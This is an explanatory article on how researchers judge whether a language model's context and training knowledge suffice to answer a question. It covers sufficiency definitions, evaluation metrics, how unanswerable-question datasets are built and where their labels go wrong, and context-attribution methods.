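# Detecting Whether a Language Model Has Enough Information to Answer a Question

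## What it means for an input to contain enough information

A language model can answer a question using what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) and any text supplied with the question (its context), such as a passage, a set of retrieved documents or a patient's notes. If the two together lack the information needed, the model often produces a fluent wrong answer anyway. Researchers therefore look for ways to judge whether the model has enough information for a particular input, preferably before it answers. If it does not, the system can abstain (decline to answer, or tell the user that information is missing) or search for more.

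In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) of Google illustrate the problem with a trivia question: which famous laboratory kept its central database of error messages in room 404, giving the "Page Not Found" error its number? A reader can answer from a passage that places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another passage explains that a 404 error means a web server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typo in the address or because somebody moved or deleted the page. This passage is on the right subject and shares many words with the question, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

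Cases like this are common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program fetches documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. Search programs usually rank documents by relevance, and the passage about mistyped addresses is highly relevant.

### From text to a probability

Before the network does anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding something to the vector at each position, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

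*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (attention) + (feed-forward).

The attention part gathers information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. The vectors at each layer and position are the model's activations. Because attention uses all earlier positions, the activation at the last token of the input can carry information about the whole question and passage.

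After its last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, in this case −0.22 − 0.69 = −0.91. If deleting a sentence from the passage cuts the answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.04, its log-probability falls by 2.3.

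The network computes a distribution over next tokens for any input, even when the passage lacks the answer, and it outputs "I don't know" only if training has made those words probable. Because the output is sampled, the same input can yield a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An input therefore has a success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

### Whether the text settles the answer, and whether the model gets it right

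A person who compares the two passages about room 404 is asking whether the text settles the answer. An engineer deciding whether to show a model's output to a customer is asking whether this model, given this text, will answer correctly. These questions are easy to confuse. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps retrieving documents until it has enough information. To keep the two questions separate, the system instructs the language model that judges the documents to mark them insufficient whenever they do not clearly support an answer, even if the model learned the answer in training.

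A text can be sufficient or insufficient to answer a question, and a model can answer correctly or incorrectly, which gives four combinations. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) measured cases of all four by sampling ten answers per input. One input describes a two-day-old boy who vomits bile, has passed no stool since birth and has a swollen abdomen. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. When the notes included an X-ray and a biopsy that found no such cells, the text was sufficient, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, named the disease in all ten answers.

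The history alone leaves other kinds of obstruction possible, so it doesn't determine the answer, yet two of the ten answers were correct. Adding the X-ray, which shows an obstruction but not its cause, raised that to four. Correct answers from insufficient text are common and have several sources. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts examples of them into eight types. A blind guess has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question or a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the model fills a gap with parametric knowledge. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses without their roles, and the model supplies the rest from training. Some correct answers remained even after the researchers removed every question the model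 could answer without context, so a text can help without being sufficient.

A model can answer wrongly whether or not the input contains enough information, and one question illustrates both cases. Dataset builders assembled it from three simpler questions, which tends to produce clumsy wording: when did the party that Alaskans usually vote for win power over "the determiner of rules of the US House and US Senate"? One paragraph points to the Republicans and another to the Senate. Neither gives a date, and with only these two paragraphs, all ten of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were wrong. A third paragraph supplies the date, January 2015, but with all three, eight of the ten answers were still wrong. The model had the information it needed but failed to combine it, and the third paragraph also contains a plausible but wrong date, January 2007. Li and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step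 reasoning and asked for only the answer, so it would probably get more than two in ten right if allowed to reason.

Abstention adds a further outcome. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of question and context, chosen to be difficult, and counted how often models of 2024 were correct, abstained or were wrong:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong (%) |
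| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

The sample is small, so gaps of a few points between models mean little, and all four models are now old. Comparing each model's results on sufficient and insufficient text is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks cautious when the text is sufficient, with 3% wrong answers, but it answers wrongly in more than a third of cases when the text is insufficient. On standard question-answering benchmarks, where an automatic judge labeled the contexts, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Many of those questions are easier to guess or to answer from memory.

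### Sufficiency as a property of the text

Joren and colleagues define sufficient context using only a question Q and a context C. The pair has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given the information in C. An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to that kind of question. For example, if Q asks for a birthplace, A′ must be a place.

This is very permissive on its own, but the accompanying explanation tightens it by requiring the context to contain everything needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information makes the context insufficient. Three further rules cover difficult cases.

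Many questions are multi-hop, meaning that the reader has to combine several facts, without inventing a link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. If the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient to answer where he was born.

Context can be sufficient even when the question is ambiguous. Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context includes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This context is sufficient because it distinguishes the two people and answers the question for each.

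A context may also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. For example, under the rule, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as one in France. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

The Ali example shows why the one-sentence definition needs the rules. "France" is a plausible answer given "Ali lives in Paris", so the definition by itself would count the text as sufficient, and most readers would too. Judging the text alone still takes knowledge of the world, such as that Texas has a Paris, that Marseille is in France and that no railway crosses the Atlantic. The definition does not specify how much of this knowledge a reader may use, so some cases are borderline. For example, one context describes *Mickey's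 Safari in Letterland* as a video game and mentions separately that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. The question asks who first voiced the character whose series the game belongs to. The automatic judge that Joren and colleagues built marked this context as insufficient because it never places the game in the Mickey Mouse series, though I doubt every human annotator would agree.

The definition deliberately doesn't require a correct answer. Judging sufficiency is most useful when a user asks a question, and at that point nobody has the correct answer. Leaving the answer out also keeps mistakes in a benchmark's answer key from affecting the label. Entailment, an older test, checks whether the text supports a given answer. If it does, the context is sufficient, but a context can also be sufficient because it supports a different answer, such as one about another person with the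 same name.

That other answer may be false. Cernipedia's *Room 404*, for example, calls the story in the CERN passage a myth. Robert Cailliau, who devised the web's error codes with Tim Berners-Lee, has stated that the number has no link to a room. The question therefore rests on a false premise, which the passage repeats, but the context is still sufficient by the definition. The reliability of the source has to be checked separately.

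The verdict is also all-or-nothing, a limit that *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out. It contrasts these labels with a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) keeps the yes/no label but applies it to a series of growing contexts for the same question. The sufficiency boundary is the first context that supports the correct answer. If an answer depends on two facts, a model should normally abstain when it has only one, answer when it has both, and keep its answer when a distractor (a passage on a related subject that does not help) is added.

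### Sufficiency as a model's chance of success

Li and colleagues object to something more basic than the number of levels. Whether evidence is enough, they argue, depends on who is answering. They call a question together with one particular subset of the available evidence an evidence state, *x*, and measure its sufficiency by

*p*\*(*x*) = the probability that an answer sampled from a given model, with *x* as input, is correct.

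In practice, they sample ten answers and estimate the probability as the share that a grader accepts. With only ten samples, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true probability is 0.5.

By this measure, the Hirschsprung notes score 0.2 with the history alone and 1.0 with the biopsy, and the complete set of paragraphs about the Senate scores 0.2. Some models also succeed more often than others with the same evidence. The success rate averaged over all evidence states in a test set of three-step questions was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 for the much larger Kimi K2.6. The two models reached 0.50 and 0.71 on free-text diagnosis, but 0.81 and 0.82 when they only had to choose among four abdominal diseases.

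A high success rate does not show that the evidence justified the answer. Flipping a coin on a yes/no question gives a success rate of 0.5 without any evidence. *p*\* also depends on the whole answering procedure, so using a different prompt or turning step-by-step reasoning back on can change it even when the text stays the same.

The two definitions suit different uses. The text-based definition helps builders work out whether the search program or the model caused a wrong answer, because its label stays the same when they replace the model. It also suits cases where an answer must rest on the documents, such as when a reader will check the citation. The chance of success is more directly relevant to deciding whether to answer now or look for more evidence. If a system answered whenever the text was sufficient and abstained otherwise, it would withhold many correct answers and still fail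 in cases like the one about the Senate. But measuring *p*\* requires the correct answer, so a system in use can only predict it. Li and colleagues' method, SuffiCE, trains a model to make this prediction.

### What the model can answer without the text

One account excludes parametric knowledge and the other counts it. The limit of this knowledge is the knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a model can answer correctly from training alone and those it cannot. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three nested boundaries. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-answer pairs that express the same fact in different ways, and counts a question as passed if the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold.

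The universal boundary encloses everything that people know and can express as questions and answers. Inside it, the parametric boundary encloses what a specific model has stored, meaning the facts it gives correctly for at least one phrasing of the question. The outward boundary is the narrowest and encloses the facts the model gives correctly for every phrasing that someone has tried.

The right remedy depends on where a fact falls relative to these boundaries. Suppose a model gives an actress's role correctly when a question is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another. The fact is inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one, and a better prompt may be enough. If no wording works but the fact is recorded somewhere, the model needs a document that contains it. If nobody knows the answer, neither a better prompt nor a document will help.

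Only the outward boundary can be measured directly. Nobody can try every phrasing, so a model that passes or fails on all ten wordings tested might do the opposite on an eleventh.

### Four measures of a detector

Suppose a detector assigns four inputs a confidence that the model will answer correctly, and the model then answers:

| Input | Confidence | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | correct |
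| B | 0.8 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | correct |
| D | 0.1 | wrong |

F1 applies to yes/no verdicts, so the confidences first need a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector predicts success for A, B and C. Two of these three predictions are right, so precision is 0.67. Those two are the only inputs the model answered correctly, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.8, and it is high only when both are high.

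Joren and colleagues used an entailment model, TRUE-NLI, to label their 115 pairs. Its published precision of 0.94, recall of 0.73 and F1 of 0.82 correspond to finding 45 of the 62 sufficient contexts and wrongly labeling 3 others sufficient. One would expect low recall from a test that accepts a context only if it supports the answer in the key.

AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The table has four such pairs (A–B, A–D, C–B and C–D), and the detector orders all but C–B correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

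The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the score is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.205. Researchers who have sampled several answers per input can replace the single outcome with the success rate. For example, if the confidence is 0.5 and two of ten answers are correct, the input contributes (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09.

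A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Among all inputs given a confidence of 0.7, about 70% of the answers should be correct, and checking this takes far more than four inputs. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change, but worsens the Brier score to 0.239. A detector that assigned 0.5 to all four inputs would exactly match the overall frequency of correct answers but would be useless for deciding which of the four to answer.

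## How questions with missing information are built and labelled

To test a detector, researchers need many pairs of question and context, each labelled for whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. Sufficient pairs are easy to find, because question-answering datasets already match questions with passages that answer them. Somebody has to make the insufficient pairs, and most ways of making them leave traces that a detector can use to score well without checking whether the context answers the question.

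### Writing questions that a passage does not answer

The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD 2.0. Its predecessor contained only answerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to add 53,775 questions that the same paragraphs don't answer. For example, a paragraph about the US Endangered Species Act mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give.

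Two rules were meant to block shortcuts. The question had to refer to things in the paragraph, because otherwise a program could spot unanswerable questions by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, in this case the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Otherwise a program could detect, for example, that the answer had to be a company and the paragraph mentioned none. These wrong answers accounted for about half of the mistakes that both people and programs made on unanswerable questions.

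Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to detect. The best system of 2018 scored 89.6 when a program had replaced names, numbers and adjectives in answerable questions, and 83.0 when it had paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article. On the crowdworkers' questions it scored 67.6. (These scores measure word overlap with the correct answer and give full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question.)

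Crowdworkers also tend to reuse a few methods. In a sample of 100 of their questions, they swapped a name, number or date from the paragraph for another in 21 and used an antonym in 20. In one case, the paragraph was about how the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread, and the crowdworker asked whose extinction made rainforests decline. A detector can handle such cases by looking for a word that conflicts with the passage, but this doesn't work when the context merely leaves something out.

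In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SQuAD 2.0. It abstained on 78% of that dataset's unanswerable questions. They then gave it simpler questions about single sentences, such as when an arrest took place, given only "He was arrested for his crimes". It abstained on only 28% of these questions when the sentence contained nothing of the type asked for, and on 21% when the sentence contained a wrong answer of that type.

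The rule about plausible answers may explain the 28%. The crowdworkers had to make sure a wrong answer of the right type was present, so BERT had little chance to learn what to do when there was none. Training it first on sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral raised the two figures to 76% and 46%. A newer detector trained on a single dataset can have the same kind of gap.

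### Deleting the supporting passages

Deleting information from the text supplied with an existing question is cheaper than paying people to write new questions. In HotpotQA, a dataset of two-step questions, each question comes with two passages that support the answer and eight distractors. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) removed the supporting passages to produce insufficient contexts. Other dataset builders remove only a sentence or phrase.

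Simple deletion has several weaknesses. If the two deleted passages aren't replaced, eight remain instead of ten, and a detector can learn to predict the label by counting passages. One of the remaining eight may also contain the missing fact. And some questions need fewer facts than their builders intended. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first, but the passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title without that step. If a builder deleted the passage that identifies the author, the label would change to insufficient, but the model could still answer correctly.

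Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to avoid these problems. They chained simple questions into questions of two to four steps. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). They removed chains in which a trained model could answer the later question without seeing the earlier answer.

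The builders then gave each question two contexts of 20 paragraphs. One contains all the supporting paragraphs, plus distractors. For the other, they picked a step at random and left out every paragraph containing its answer. If they picked the first step of the Namibia question, no paragraph would mention Sam Nujoma. The label can't be guessed from the question or the number of paragraphs, since both are the same in each case. One of the researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with 45 of the labels.

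### Swapping in a similar passage

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, each with a Wikipedia article in which annotators marked the paragraph that answers it, if there was one. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) built cases with missing information by replacing this paragraph with another from the same article. They chose the unmarked paragraph closest in meaning to the question, using a program that turns texts into vectors. For instance, they paired a search for when the NBA added the three-point line with a paragraph about a soccer league that also had a three-point line.

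In their version of MuSiQue, a sufficient context contains only the supporting paragraphs. An insufficient context has the most similar available paragraph in place of each missing one, so again the two can't be told apart by the number of paragraphs.

A passage can share many words with a question and still be about a different topic. *Yes, No or IDK* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2022) pairs yes/no questions with the passages that share the most nouns and verbs with them. The questions and passages all come from one existing dataset, so neither the question nor the passage reveals the label on its own. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the new pairs and found 93–95% of the labels correct. But in the test portion, one judged 43% of the passages unrelated to their questions and the other judged 63% unrelated, and a detector that only compared topics would label all of those pairs correctly.

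The closer the substitute paragraph is to the question, the more likely it is to contain the answer. For example, one user searched for where in the body the ileum is. The substitute paragraph describes the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine, but the dataset labels the question unanswerable because annotators had marked a different paragraph as the answer.

### Writing documents that no model has seen

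For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a company hired writers to invent 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words each, such as a report of a ransomware attack on a fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions per article after reading only an automatic summary. A third group looked for the answers in the full text and found none for about a fifth of the 89,770 questions. The question writers had not meant these to mislead, so the questions are less likely to reflect the habits of SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers.

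Models from 2024 did poorly on RepLiQA without the articles. On TriviaQA, whose questions concern real facts, they did about as well without documents as with them. RepLiQA loses its advantage once models have trained on it. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues released the dataset in five parts, the last in June 2025. Models trained since then may have seen all of it.

### When the model already knows the answer

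One MuSiQue question asks which currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. A reader is meant to work out that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. If the paragraph about currency is removed, the question is labelled unanswerable because the text no longer states the answer, but almost any language model can still supply it. A detector that correctly predicts the model will succeed is therefore marked wrong.

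Jain and Garimella tried to remove such cases. They asked GPT-4o every question without any text, had a second model check the answers, and dropped the questions GPT-4o answered correctly. This cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291 and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset built from Wikipedia, from 12,576 to 5,672. The answerable part of MuSiQue shrank from 2,417 to 1,489. A set of questions about BBC articles lost only 14 of 278.

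The filter is crude because one attempt per question cannot distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. Other researchers sample repeatedly for this reason. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes questions such as which of two films came out first, which GPT-4o could get right by guessing. The filtered set is also specific to GPT-4o. A newer model will have learned some of the remaining answers, so anyone testing it should filter again using that model.

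### Why real questions go unanswered

Natural Questions also contains searches for which annotators found no answer anywhere in the article. To find out why, Asai and Choi (*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, 2021) examined 800 unanswerable questions, 450 of them from Natural Questions. They chose only questions that the original annotators had unanimously marked as having no answer.

| Reason | Share of the 450 (%) | Example |
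| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear, or not a question | 38 | "the judds love can build a bridge album" |
| The article lacks the fact | 25 | when season 2 of *This Is Us* came out on DVD |
| No single paragraph gives a full explanation | 20 | how a Bernese differs from a Swiss mountain dog |
| The annotators missed the answer | 8 | who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* |
| The answer combines several paragraphs or articles | 6 | how many Indian states have an international border |
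| False premise | 3 | which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 |

Only the second row clearly describes a missing fact. No document would help with the largest group. An earlier check of 100 unanswerable items, in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), found that 20 were not questions. The rows about explanations and combined paragraphs partly reflect the dataset's rule that annotators mark a question unanswerable if the information is spread over several paragraphs. Some of those articles would be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

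The other 350 questions came from TyDi QA, a dataset of questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. In the five languages that Asai and Choi examined, missing facts accounted for 50–74% of cases. "Unanswerable" therefore describes a different mix of problems in each dataset, and a detector trained on one mix may have learned little about another.

### Wrong and debatable labels

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) examined 100 cases where their detector disagreed with the label, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from the swapped version of Natural Questions. The label was wrong in 26 cases, 18 of them from Natural Questions. Another 21 inputs were ambiguous or hard to interpret, for instance because the passage said "the city" and only the missing article title gave its name. The remaining 53 were real detector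 errors.

Less than a quarter of all labels are wrong, because mislabeled cases are more common among a good detector's mistakes than in the dataset as a whole. The detector misclassified roughly a fifth of its test examples, so the wrong labels among its mistakes would amount to about 5% of the data. This estimate excludes any wrong labels that the detector agreed with.

Datasets can also label a question answerable when the passage lacks the needed information. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes/no questions that two datasets treated as answerable and marked 9% and 13% of them as unanswerable. One asks whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentions Australia. A MuSiQue example in Lavi and colleagues' paper looks doubtful for a similar reason. The text gives Wenzhou as Ye Rongguang's birthplace and mentions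 a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. The dataset treats this as enough to determine Ye's county of birth.

Some labels depend on how strictly one reads the text. FaithEval, a test of whether models stick to the text, removed a sentence stating that teachers are at high risk of burnout and labeled the question of what teachers are at high risk for as unanswerable. The remaining text still names occupational stress as a hazard of the job, and Jain and Garimella's detector accepted that as an answer. Some of the detector's apparent reading errors came from applying a looser standard than the labels did. When it was told to accept only explicit statements, its accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 69.5% to 84.1%.

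### How to read a score

A score means little without a baseline. Asai and Choi trained a classifier to predict answerability from the question alone, and compared its accuracy with that of leading systems that also saw the text:

| Dataset | Always the most common label (%) | Question only (%) | Question and text (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |
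| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

On Natural Questions, the wording of the question alone accounted for more than half of the improvement over always giving the most common label. A detector could reach 75% accuracy on this dataset without using the text. The text matters much more on SQuAD 2.0.

Wrong labels also limit the score a detector can reach. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of 100 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 had an answer. Questions with that label make up half of the test data, so a perfect reader would score about 96.5%, even if every other label were right. The system with 94.1% was already close to that limit in 2021, and small differences between detectors near it are weak evidence of which one reads better.

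Scoring in pairs rules out some shortcuts. The full version of MuSiQue pairs each question with two contexts, one with enough information to answer it and one without, and a system gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. A detector that uses only the question must label both contexts the same way, so it scores zero, while coin flips would get a quarter of the pairs right. A detector with 80% accuracy on each context and independent errors would score 64%.

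A high score on pairs measures only how well a model detects the kind of gap that the builders created. BERT's results on the arrest question and others like it show that such a score can be a poor predictor of how well the model detects a different kind. A high score also doesn't show that the model will answer correctly when the text is sufficient.

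## Removing parts of the input to see what the answer depends on

Dataset builders delete passages to create questions with missing information, and researchers delete parts of an input to learn what a model's answer depends on. If deleting a sentence makes the answer much less probable, the model was probably relying on that sentence. This is called context attribution when the deleted parts belong to the context. It requires access to the model's token probabilities but no labeled examples. However, what the model relies on can differ from what a reader would need to answer the question.

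### Deleting one unit at a time

The first step is to divide the input into units, which can be tokens, phrases, sentences or whole passages. Smaller units locate information more precisely but require more runs. The model then answers the question with the full context, and a program records the log-probability of that answer. Next, the program removes one unit and has the model compute the log-probability of the same answer given the shortened input, without generating a new one. The program then puts the unit back and repeats the process with the next unit.

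For a question *Q*, a context *C* and an answer *A*, the leave-one-out score of unit *i* is

*s*ᵢ = ln *p*(*A* | *Q*, *C*) − ln *p*(*A* | *Q*, *C* without unit *i*).

A score of 2.3 means removing the unit cut the answer's probability to a tenth of its original value. A score near zero means removing it made little difference, and a negative score means the answer became more probable. Scoring *n* units takes *n* + 1 runs. *A* is usually the model's own answer, so if that answer is wrong, a high score shows which unit the model based its mistake on.

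The simplest way to remove a unit is to delete its words, but this can leave a broken sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) leaves the tokens in place and blocks the model's attention to them in every layer. Other methods replace each token's vector with a neutral one.

Leave-one-out scores are misleading when two units contain the same information. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 when at least one of them is in the input and 0.2 when neither is. Each passage scores ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, but removing both lowers the log-probability by ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. Discarding every passage that scores zero would therefore remove the fact from the input.

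The opposite problem arises when an answer needs several units together. For example, answering who succeeded Namibia's first president takes two steps, and each step requires its own paragraph. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.9 with both paragraphs and 0.2 with one or neither. Each paragraph then scores 1.5. These scores add up to 3.0, but removing both paragraphs together gives a score of only 1.5.

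Some methods therefore remove several units at once. ContextCite, a widely used method from 2024, repeatedly keeps or drops each unit at random and records the answer's probability. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), it then fits a linear model to predict the answer's probability (on a logit scale) from which units were present, and uses each unit's weight as its score. In the example with two redundant passages, removing the first doesn't change the answer's log-probability if the second is present, but lowers it by 1.5 if the second is absent. If each passage is present half the time, a linear model fitted to the log-probabilities gives both a weight of 0.75. These weights correctly show that both passages matter, but the model wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the log-probability by 0.75.

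Deleting a unit tests whether the model needs it, but testing whether the unit is enough requires keeping it and deleting the others. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran both tests on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six passages each. They first measured how much the six passages improved a model's accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by one attribution method, TracLLM, were enough to produce the entire improvement. Removing those three lost only 44% of it, so the other three could partly replace them.

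Neither test covers every combination of units, and even ten units have 1,024 subsets. Li and colleagues calculated their success rates by running a model on a selection of subsets.

### Do models detect that evidence is missing?

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of what information fact-checking models treat as sufficient. A fact-checking model takes a claim and some evidence, and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. Removing a necessary detail from the evidence should change the verdict to "not enough information".

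Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on each of three datasets based on Wikipedia. Most claims in FEVER require a single sentence of evidence. HoVer's claims require two to four sentences from different articles, and its "not supported" label covers both refuted claims and claims with missing information. VitaminC is built from edits to Wikipedia, so the same claim can appear with two similar sentences, one that supports it and one that refutes it.

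A program then removed either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one. These parts were prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers such as adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates. For example, one claim was that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. The evidence describes it as a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976". Without this clause, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

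The researchers used only claims that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. They collected 1,000 cases in which all three models still treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, 1,000 in which all three treated it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which the models disagreed. Three crowdworkers, told not to use outside knowledge, judged each case, and the majority decided the label. These 3,000 cases make up the SufficientFacts dataset.

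| Verdict of the three models | People: still sufficient | People: insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sufficient | 570 | 430 |
| Models disagreed | 177 | 823 |
| All insufficient | 28 | 972 |

When all three models changed their verdict, people nearly always agreed that something necessary was missing. When none of them did, people still found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases. An unchanged output is therefore much weaker evidence than a changed one. (The 43% is not the models' error rate on all omissions, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of the three kinds of case.)

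Missing sentences were harder for the models to detect than missing phrases. When all three models classified the evidence as sufficient, people disagreed in 275 of the 400 cases with a missing sentence (69%) and 155 of the 600 with a missing phrase (26%). The worst results were on HoVer, where the models have to combine sentences. Some of these models also relied only partly on the evidence. BERT classified 36% of HoVer's claims as supported even when it received no evidence. On FEVER and VitaminC, fewer than 4% of claims got a definite verdict without evidence.

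The kind of phrase removed also mattered. When necessary information was missing, the models detected the gap 63% of the time for dates but only 21% of the time for adverbs. One claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without "heavily", the evidence still says that he revised it, so a model can easily miss that it no longer supports the whole claim.

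### Training on shortened evidence

Atanasova and colleagues also used omissions to create training data without paying for labels. To train BERT, for example, they shortened evidence from the training set and added the cases that RoBERTa and ALBERT both judged "not enough information" to BERT's training data with that label. People agreed with 972 of the 1,000 unanimous verdicts, which suggests that most of these labels are correct, although only two models had to agree on them.

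The program made two more kinds of example to discourage the models from relying on shared words. It picked the non-evidence sentence from the same article that shared the most words with the claim. It then either added this sentence to the full evidence and kept the original label, or used the sentence alone and labeled the evidence insufficient.

The researchers tried adding these examples to the training set and, separately, using them in a contrastive loss. This loss moves the model's internal vector for the full evidence closer to the vector for the evidence with an extra sentence, and away from the vectors for insufficient evidence. Adding the examples to the training set worked better in most comparisons.

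The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 17.8 F1 points on SufficientFacts. The largest gain for a single model in its detailed results is slightly smaller, at 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer (from 58.2 to 75.0). The models did not get worse at ordinary fact checking, and F1 on the original test sets rose by up to 2.6 points.

The same program made the omissions for training and testing, so the models may have partly learned to detect the particular kinds of gap it creates. A second test instead replaced the evidence for each claim with the evidence for another claim that shared many words with it. Before training on omissions, the three models recognized 82–85% of these cases as insufficient on FEVER and 70–81% on VitaminC. After that training, they recognized 90–95% on FEVER. On VitaminC, BERT and RoBERTa improved, but ALBERT fell from 81% to 76%.

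### Cutting the input down to a few words

Repeatedly deleting words shows how little input a model needs to give the same answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested DrQA, a model that answered questions from SQuAD, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0, by selecting words from a passage. They left the passage intact and removed the least important word from the question, recalculating the importance of the remaining words after each removal and stopping just before the answer changed.

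The questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. One passage says that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet DrQA still selected the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could not make sense of most of the shortened questions, and their F1 fell from 81 with the full questions to 32.

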